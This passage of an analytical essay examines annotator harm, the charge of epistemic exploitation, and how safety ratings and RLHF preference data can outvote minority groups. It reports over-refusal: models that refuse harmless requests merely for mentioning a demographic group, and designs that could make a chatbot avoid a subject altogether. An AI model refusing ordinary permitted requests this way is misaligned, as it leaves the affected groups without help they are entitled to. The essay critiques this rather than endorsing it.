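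Many of these moderators saw images of terrorism or child abuse, so their rates don't carry over directly to people who label text. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies of hateful material. In two experiments, exposure had a large effect on depressive symptoms. If scores followed a bell curve, the average exposed participant had more symptoms than roughly 87 per cent of those not exposed. Two experiments are limited evidence, and the review found no clear effect on negative emotions about the content itself.

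There is little evidence on whether members of the target group suffer more. *The Distinct Impacts of Content Moderation*, a study of Black moderators, notes that earlier research had not examined the specific harm to the people whom hate speech affects most. In a small study, *Reducing the Emotional Distress of Content Moderators through LLM-based Target Substitution*, Jafari and Allan asked 25 students, who were women, Muslim or LGBTQ, to judge 40 posts each. On a scale from 0 to 1, average distress was 0.54 for posts about the students' own group and 0.57 for posts about other groups.

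This doesn't show that annotators are safe from extra harm. Eight of the nine LGBTQ students were also women, so posts about "other" groups were often about them too. Forty posts also can't reproduce the effect of months of work, or of seeing the same abuse again after logging off.

Methods that ask annotators to draw on their own lives may add to the burden. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) tested "reflexive annotating", in which people consider how their position affects their labels. Some found themselves revisiting emotionally charged memories, and others struggled to put an intuitive judgment into words. Written reasons would make an outvoted label more convincing, but providing them can be upsetting or difficult for the annotator.

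### The charge of exploitation

Even work that causes no illness can be unfair. In *Epistemic Exploitation*, Berenstain (2016) uses the title term for cases where privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about their oppression. This work is typically unpaid, unrecognised and emotionally tiring, and it takes time away from people's own projects. Marginalised people also face a double bind. In one example, a white stranger touches a Black woman's hair, and a male acquaintance asks the woman why she objected so rudely. She can either explain herself yet again or refuse and risk being stereotyped as an angry Black woman.

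The charge applies to an annotation project that asks for free advice, demands proof of every claim and then lets the majority decide. Cardiff University's *Epistemic Exploitation and Ontic Burnout* describes how people can use standpoint theory itself to make the oppressed responsible for ending prejudice. If a company concludes that only the targets of abuse can recognise it, the other annotators have an excuse not to learn how.

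Uli avoided much of this. The team paid its annotators, let them leave at any time and named them as co-authors, except for one who asked to stay anonymous. Berenstain allows that people may freely choose to teach others about their oppression, so the project doesn't seem exploitative in her sense. It still took time from activists with other commitments, and Arora and colleagues say they found little guidance on what to pay such experts.

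Consent is a weaker defence when refusing won't stop the project. An essay from Philosophie InDebate uses the term "epistemic extortion" for institutional projects that will affect a community and go ahead with or without its participation. A transgender woman who declines to label posts will still live with the filter, but other people will have designed it. Neal (2018) responds to Berenstain in *Epistemic Entrapment* by emphasising a right of exit. That right protects an individual who wants to leave, but the community has no power over the project unless its members can stop it or change its aims.

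### Pay, limits and control

Annotators need to be able to refuse work without losing income. In their review of annotation research, Munir and colleagues propose a right to turn down projects without getting a lower rating or fewer offers of work later. Uli let its annotators skip any question, but it tied their pay to the number of posts. Annotators paid this way lose money when they take a break, and also when they skip a post, unless the project pays for skipped posts. Hourly pay would remove the pressure to take fewer breaks and skip fewer posts.

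If the people a post hurts most are the most likely to skip it, the remaining labels will make it look milder than it is, so projects should not count a skipped post as harmless. The Uli team asked annotators who skipped every question to leave a note, which at least lets them distinguish distress from confusion.

*NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends at most three hours of annotation a day, with regular breaks and meetings where people can raise problems, and says such precautions are enough to protect annotators' mental health. That claim is too confident, because the international moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study averaged three hours a day on distressing material and nearly half passed the cut-off for depression. Their material was often worse than text, but the figures give no reason to think three hours a day is safe.

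Support services are also only a partial answer. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used them had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress was not significantly lower. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed. An annotator who has told an employer about her sexuality or religion may have particular reason to want a counsellor from outside the company.

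Jafari and Allan tried disguising the target, for example by turning a remark about bakers into one about hobbits. For posts about the students' own group, this reduced their distress by 15 per cent but also reduced their accuracy by 10 per cent. The method seems badly suited to amplification, because it hides the group that the annotator has special knowledge of.

Paying annotators is easier than giving them control over the finished data. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) presents participatory annotation workshops as an alternative to work that is often underpaid and without legal protection. Uli's annotators helped shape the questions, but the team released the dataset under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit, including companies whose aims the annotators might oppose. The open licence also helps other activists build tools, so giving up control may have been worthwhile. A group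 that wants to keep control over how its data is used would need a more restrictive licence or a committee that approves each use.

Crediting annotators can also conflict with protecting their privacy. Uli's labels don't include names, but the paper lists nearly all the annotators as authors, and each language had only a few annotators. Someone who knew them might guess who gave which labels.

### Sending only the disputed posts

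Waseem suggests that activists label only the posts on which other annotators disagree, which would reduce both cost and the activists' exposure to abuse. Suppose three general annotators independently label 10,000 posts. In this invented example, each flags 80 per cent of plainly abusive posts, but only 5 per cent of disguised abuse and 5 per cent of harmless posts. Activists then read every post on which the three disagree.

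| Kind of post | Total | Sent to the activists |
|---|---|---|
| Plain abuse | 800 | 384 |
| Disguised abuse | 200 | 29 |
| Harmless | 9,000 | 1,283 |

The activists read about 1,700 posts instead of 10,000, and are spared more than half of the plain abuse. But they never see 171 of the 200 disguised posts, where their knowledge would matter most, because all three general annotators judged those posts not abusive. Each hour of reading may also feel worse, since about a quarter of the posts they read are abusive, compared with a tenth of the whole collection.

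Real annotators share such gaps, as the two students in Patton's Chicago study did over hand gestures. For their chatbot experiment, Munir and colleagues deliberately wrote posts that an unfamiliar reader would not flag at first sight but that someone with direct experience might well read differently. A rule that applies only when annotators disagree would tend to miss those posts. It would also leave a friendly use of a reclaimed slur labelled as abuse if every outsider flagged it.

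A project can reduce the problem by also sending the activists a random sample of posts on which the others agreed. In the example, sampling one in twenty of the posts that all three passed would add about 395 posts, of which about nine would be disguised abuse. Nine posts are too few to correct the dataset directly, but they would show that the general annotators were missing abuse, and roughly how often. If several used the same phrase, the project could search for it in the other posts and explain it in the guidelines. The general annotators could then catch more of this abuse, and the activists would have to read less of it.

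## Safety ratings and preference data for language models

Because a chatbot writes its own text, its developers need people to judge its answers as well as other people's posts. For safety ratings, annotators read a conversation and say whether the chatbot's answer is safe. For preference data, they compare two answers and choose the better one. In both cases, a small group can be outvoted, and the chatbot may then insult the group's members or refuse to discuss them.

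### Safety ratings from a balanced pool

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected safety ratings from far more people than most projects use. The raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into an unsafe answer. In one set, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed to recruit equal numbers from 12 groups defined by age and by race or ethnicity. In a second set of 990 conversations, 173 raters in India and the United States gave 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

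The researchers dropped 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), who analysed both sets in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, add that unusually frequent disagreement with other raters was one of the warning signs, although each case was checked by hand. Using disagreement this way can remove careful raters who disagree with the majority. The removals don't seem to have fallen mainly on one racial group, since they included six of 29 Black raters, five of 30 white raters and none of the 22 Latino raters. Fourteen of the 19 were men.

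Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, on harm, bias, misinformation, political content and policy breaches. A single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". This rule produces more false alarms, much as flagging a post whenever any one group objects does. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to 2 per cent of the questions at random would rate about 28 per cent of harmless conversations unsafe.

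In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and disagreed with the raters' majority on 34 per cent of them. The experts saw a danger that the majority didn't in 30 per cent of the conversations, and the majority saw one that the experts didn't in 4 per cent. Recruiting a diverse pool therefore did not make its majority verdict more cautious than the experts'.

Black and white raters differed widely on one exchange, in which a user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Homan and colleagues report that 70 per cent of Black raters and 36 per cent of white raters called this unsafe. So did a majority of the full pool, 61 of 104 raters, which most people would consider the right judgement. But an ordinary project has three to five raters. At those rates, a majority of five white raters would call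 the answer unsafe about 25 per cent of the time, and a majority of five Black raters about 84 per cent.

Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found that race on its own made little clear difference after they controlled for gender, age and education. Combinations of race and gender mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to see a problem and East Asian women were less likely, so grouping them as "Asian women" would have averaged out two opposite tendencies. As with Larimore's tweets, giving Black raters extra weight would matter mainly on a few subjects, such as racial violence.

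### Images that some groups found harmful

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to images that AI generates from written prompts. Their dataset, DIVE, has ratings from 637 people in 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups. Raters from 20 to 30 of these groups saw each of the 1,000 images with its prompt, and rated how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it. This is close to the separation of questions that Cercas Curry and colleagues want.

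People apparently differ more in what hurts them than in what they think hurts others. When raters judged the two kinds of harm separately, a randomly chosen Black rater gave a higher score than a randomly chosen white rater with a probability of 0.57 for harm to themselves and 0.53 for harm to others. The gap between women and men narrowed in the same way, from 0.55 to 0.52.

Rastogi and colleagues tested what an ordinary project would miss by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everybody else. They counted the images that were usually unsafe by the group's average rating and safe by the others' average.

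- South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 images for bias that the other raters passed. This is about 5 or 6 per cent of the 450 images in that category.
- White raters passed 17 such images that the rest flagged.
- Women flagged between nine and 14 images in each category that men passed, and most of what men flagged, women flagged too.
- South Asian raters also saw harm that others missed in violent and sexually explicit images, and Black raters in violent ones.

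Raters in narrower groups agreed more with one another. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as with raters outside the group, compared with 1.12 times for Black raters of all ages. But agreement was low everywhere (0.24 for the whole pool, where 1 is perfect), so even the younger Black raters often disagreed with one another.

The DIVE raters also saw much bias in images that an earlier team of raters, trained in safety policy, had passed. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that current safety checks miss problems that a diverse pool is more likely to catch. That is plausible, but the study's design favours the diverse pool. The researchers chose images on which the trained raters had disagreed, preferring those that someone had submitted as unsafe but most of the trained raters had called safe. They also used the higher of each DIVE rater's two harm scores.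 A random sample of images would probably show a smaller gap.

American or ethnic categories are also a poor guide to the rest of the world. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive English-language comments were, and found that judgments varied with region and raters' moral values. Raters could also answer that they did not understand a comment. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. The African raters may have been less willing to admit confusion, since it seems unlikely that they understood the English better. If so, some of the apparent difference in values comes from guessing.

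### Adding a group's rules to the majority's

Ratings show that a group objects to a conversation, but not why. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* tries to recover the reasons from the DICES labels alone. A language model first checks each conversation for a long list of concepts, such as "false claims presented as true" or "the chatbot changes the subject". An algorithm then searches for short combinations of concepts that reproduce a group's majority label. The result is a list of rules, and a conversation counts as unsafe if it matches any of them.

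For raters born from about 1980 to the mid-1990s, one rule combined false claims, a kind tone and a change of subject. It matched a conversation in which a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied by talking warmly about nature and then asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Raters of this generation tended to call the answer unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. Developers can argue about a rule like this more easily than about a bare percentage.

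The rules can also reveal raters' mistakes. Some raters marked safe responses as unsafe because the user was offensive, although the instructions were to rate only the chatbot's response. The study appears to have used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded. A developer should read a group's rules before adding them to the majority's, as proposed in the study, because a rule could reflect a misreading shared by several members.

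A more serious problem is that the rules can only add flags, which hurts groups that are already filtered too much. Suppose a lesbian asks a chatbot for a slogan for a dyke march, and it suggests one that uses the word "dyke". The majority's rules allow the answer, but it becomes unsafe once the developer adds another group's list, which has a rule against slurs in a playful tone. Lesbian raters who approve of the answer can't reverse this, because the design doesn't let them add exceptions.

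The study's justification for this design is that text is unsafe because of something it contains, but nothing it contains can make it safe. This is true of a recipe for explosives, but not of a slur in a quotation or among friends, where the surrounding words make the text harmless. A better design would let a group add exceptions to rules about itself and have someone check that, for example, an exception for lesbians' own speech doesn't also excuse abuse.

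A chatbot trained on the combined labels might learn to avoid the subject altogether. The study did not test this, but some models already do something similar. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that mentioning a demographic group could be enough to make a model refuse a harmless request. Llama-3-8B, a small and now dated model, refused 2.8 per cent of the prompts in a wholly harmless test set. The audit also found that models complied more often with harmful requests about some groups than about others. A group can therefore have too little protection from insults and too little freedom to discuss itself, and a single "safety" score would hide both problems.

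### The average and the worst-served group

Developers use preference data mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*, so that the scores predict people's choices. Under the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

*P* = *e*<sup>r₁</sup> / (*e*<sup>r₁</sup> + *e*<sup>r₂</sup>)

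Developers train the chatbot to give answers that a reward model scores highly. A single reward model fitted to all annotators' choices learns a blend of their preferences, in which each group counts according to its size.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects a small group. They used GPT-4 to imitate two groups of users with conflicting tastes, varied the ratio between them, and tested how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column, calculated from their results, weights the two groups by size.

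| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. But its overall accuracy is as high as when the groups were equal in size, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the problem.

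Chakraborty and colleagues propose training for the worst-served group instead, a principle known as maximin because it maximises the minimum. Writing *F*<sub>u</sub>(*π*) for how well a chatbot *π* satisfies group *u*, the developer looks for

max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>u</sub> *F*<sub>u</sub>(*π*)

with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Nobody has to say which group they belong to. The method starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. The developer then trains the chatbot in small steps, each time to please whichever group is currently least satisfied.

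A small example shows how the two aims differ. Nine in ten users belong to a majority and the rest to a minority, and satisfaction ranges from 0 to 1.

| | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Average | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.2 |
| Response B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

A developer who maximises average satisfaction chooses A, by 0.74 to 0.60. One who follows the maximin rule chooses B, however small the minority is, because the worst-served group gets 0.6 under B and 0.2 under A. Among 100 users, switching from A to B means the majority loses 18 points in total and the minority gains only 4. B would have the higher average only if the minority made up more than a third of users, or if each minority member were given more than 4.5 times the weight of a majority member.

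In Chakraborty's experiments, maximin helped the minority without hurting the majority. GPT-4 judged answers by each group's tastes, and the experiments measured how often it preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the original model's. When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, maximin raised this rate for the minority by 10 to 15 percentage points over ordinary training on three datasets, and the majority's rate rose slightly too. But there were only 50 test prompts, so each prompt accounted for two percentage points. The groups' tastes were also easy to reconcile. In a smaller experiment, a short, cheerful film review could satisfy both the group that wanted cheerful reviews and the group that wanted short ones.

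### When the minority's demand is harmful

People who like short answers are a numerical minority but are not marginalised, and the maximin rule treats them the same way as a group that faces abuse. It also treats a group that wants to abuse others this way. Suppose a user asks whether Muslims should be allowed to hold public office. Response A says that they have the same right as anyone else, and response B treats the matter as an open question. The 10 per cent of users who are hostile to Muslims rate A 0.2 and B 0.6, and everyone else on average rates A 0.8 and B 0.6. These are the same numbers as before, so under the maximin rule the developer must choose B.

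The result also depends on how the developer groups people. Suppose 3 per cent of users are Muslims, who rate A at 0.9 and B at 0.1. If the developer counts them as part of the majority, they hardly affect its average. If the developer counts them separately, they become the worst-served group under B, at 0.1, and maximin switches to A. Chakraborty's method forms groups from people's choices, and the experiments divided users into two groups. With only two groups here, the method could easily put Muslims in the majority, whose average would hardly reflect how badly B serves them.

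Comparing groups is also difficult because adding the same amount to every score in the formula for *P* leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Scores of 0.2 and 0.6 predict the same choices as scores of 5.2 and 5.6. People's choices therefore show which answer a group prefers, but not whether the group is better or worse off than another. Developers have to make a further assumption to fix the scale, and if that assumption gives a group low scores for everything, that group will steer the training.

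Later methods avoid part of this difficulty. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of training methods, describes one that gives more weight to the group whose choices the model currently fits worst. It reports that this narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-fitted groups by 34 per cent on one benchmark. But a group whose members answer carelessly or disagree among themselves will always be hard to fit, so it would keep its extra weight. Wang and Peters (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, compare each answer's score with earlier scores from the same preference group, so that a group with generally low scores doesn't look permanently dissatisfied. This helped models learn distinct preferences, but it gives developers no way to decide which preferences deserve to be met.

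Maximin is easier to defend after excluding responses that no group should be able to demand. The developer could first exclude answers that deny a group equal rights, then choose the remaining answer that leaves the worst-served group best off. Someone still has to decide what to exclude, and the reasons for trusting affected groups apply more to that decision than to the maximin calculation.

### Giving different groups different answers

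A chatbot can give different people different answers. In the example with responses A and B, giving A to the majority and B to the minority would raise average satisfaction to 0.78 and still leave nobody below 0.6. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) moves toward this by separating the training for each set of preferences, and reports smaller gaps between groups in a controlled test.

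Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a guarantee that holds for every group at once, even when people belong to several. They compare the satisfaction a group gets with the most it could get from any single fixed mix of answers. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the best fixed mix for the worst-served group would have given it 8 per cent more satisfaction than their method did, and 28 per cent more than a standard method that serves everybody the same mix.

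The guarantee weakens when people choose more consistently. If people pick an answer that would fully satisfy them over one that would not satisfy them at all 73 per cent of the time, then with enough data no group could have had more than about 1.08 times the satisfaction it gets. If they do so 99.3 per cent of the time, the factor is 2.5. How often people waver shows how much they care, whereas someone who always picks their favourite makes the same choices whether the difference is trivial or enormous. A simple choice between two answers is therefore a poor way to record how intensely a group minds a stereotype.

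Coffee is also an easy case because one person's choice of drink doesn't harm anyone else. If a chatbot helps a racist user write a more cutting insult, the insult harms someone else, and a method that measures users' satisfaction won't count that harm. Giving different groups separate answers suits differences in taste, such as length or tone, but it suits safety rules only where the harm falls on the user alone. It also requires the company to know or guess which groups its users belong to, which raises the same privacy problems as predicting annotators' views.

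### Communities discuss the rules

Ratings and preferences are reactions to existing answers. In *STELA*, a Google DeepMind project, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) instead asked people from under-represented communities what rules a chatbot should follow. They recruited 44 Americans: 12 women, nine Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 people of Southeast Asian background. Each community had two 90-minute online discussions, with four to six people in each.

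Experts on abuse against each community listed typical themes, such as the suggestion that Latino people are in the country illegally. The researchers then had one chatbot provoke another on these themes and selected replies that were neither clearly harmless nor clearly vile. Participants rated the replies and gave their reasons before meeting to discuss them. The researchers turned the discussions into a set of rules, had experts from the communities review it, and compared it with three sets written by AI developers.

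This project comes closer than DICES to what standpoint theorists ask for, because participants gave their reasons and heard those of others who shared some of their experience, though only for 90 minutes. It also fits Bright's preference for asking ordinary members, since participants did not have to be campaigners. However, a dozen people can't establish what most of a community thinks.

Bergman and colleagues conclude that such discussions are valuable for drawing out views that people hold but have not put into words. Their results are a method, a set of rules and a comparison of wording, so they don't show that a chatbot trained on these rules would treat the communities better. The choice of material probably also shaped the rules, because people who spend 90 minutes on examples of possible abuse will mostly discuss what a chatbot shouldn't say. A session on refusals, with examples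 such as the slogan for the dyke march, would let them say what it should be free to discuss.

### Does including more views make models less safe?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested the effect on models directly. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender, then used the ratings to train seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Raters disagreed about toxicity, helpfulness and other qualities on about 85 per cent of the answers that several people had rated.

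Keeping every rating, including dissenting ones, reduced the models' toxicity by about 53 per cent more than training on the majority's verdict did. Using a five-point scale reduced it by about 22 per cent more than using a yes-or-no question did. Part of the benefit of keeping every rating may have come from having more data, since there were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but only 1,761 answers on which to take a majority verdict. Training on a random third of the individual ratings would show how much of the gain remains with a similar amount of data.

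Models trained on white participants' ratings improved in "emotional awareness" by 4.7 percentage points more than models trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings improved in toxicity by 3.4 points more than those trained on men's. The Black participants had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, so their ratings put less pressure on a model to change. The scores don't measure which model Black users would prefer, but a developer who treated them as a measure of quality might conclude that Black people's feedback was worse. Asking Black users which model they prefer would be the obvious next experiment.

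Other recent studies find that serving small groups better means serving the rest less well, though often not by much. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) looked at public votes on which of two models gave the better answer. Non-English-speaking groups, for example, liked Gemini 2.0 Flash considerably more than Opus 4 Thinking, which was stronger overall. Choosing a mix of models to help the group with the lowest win rate modestly reduced the win rates of the best-served groups. These votes were on general quality, so they are weak evidence about safety. For safety, *PluriHarms* (2026) collected judgments on 150 prompts whose harmfulness people dispute. Safety models adapted to individual people predicted their judgments significantly better than models of the consensus did, but a developer still has to decide whose judgments to follow.

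Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, reclassified prompts from DICES and had three language models rate them instead of people. The models' ratings were highly consistent (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and varied little between demographic groups. Naseem and colleagues take this as evidence that safety evaluation can be pluralistic and cheap. The small variation between groups looks more like a warning, because Aroyo and colleagues built DICES to record how people differ, and the models' ratings may simply have lost those differences.

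### What laboratories disclose about their raters

The research datasets show that a laboratory can disclose a good deal. Google published every rating in DICES together with the rater's gender, age group and ethnicity. Participants in DIVE received $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average, or about $36 an hour, and those in STELA received $75 an hour. For DICES, however, Homan and colleagues say only that the raters were contractors whose pay complied with living wage laws. They withhold the amounts, citing privacy, although an average wage would be unlikely to identify anyone.

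Demographic disclosure is weakest for the raters whose judgments usually set the standard. Rastogi and colleagues did not collect the demographics of their trained policy raters, so they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of policy training from that of lived experience. If most of those raters were white, for example, their failure to notice bias might have little to do with the policy. A company that wants to know whether its experts consistently miss some harms needs the same demographic information about them as about its crowd raters.

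Laboratories have long been more open about what they tell raters to look for than about who the raters are. *Desired behaviors*, a study of how ethical ideas entered machine learning, traces the common instruction that answers should be helpful, honest and harmless to a 2021 Anthropic paper. Anthropic chose the words partly because they were "simple and memorable", and OpenAI and DeepMind adopted similar lists. But raters who are asked whether an answer is "harmless" must still decide who it might harm and how badly, so a laboratory that publishes the instruction without describing its raters discloses only part of the standard.

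Users of a particular chatbot can't learn from any of these papers who rated the data behind it. A useful report would give the number of raters in each group and the share of items each group judged. It would also include who wrote the rules, how the company settled disagreements, and how often the finished model failed each group, counting wrongful refusals separately from harmful answers.

Very small groups need some protection from such reports. Homan and colleagues put four Middle Eastern or North African raters in a category called "other" with three more people, so that nobody could identify them. This category showed the clearest difference by race or ethnicity, with odds of withholding a "safe" verdict about 2.6 times those of white raters. The published result doesn't show whether the Middle Eastern or North African raters caused this difference. Recruiting forty of them instead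 of four would have protected their privacy better and answered that question.
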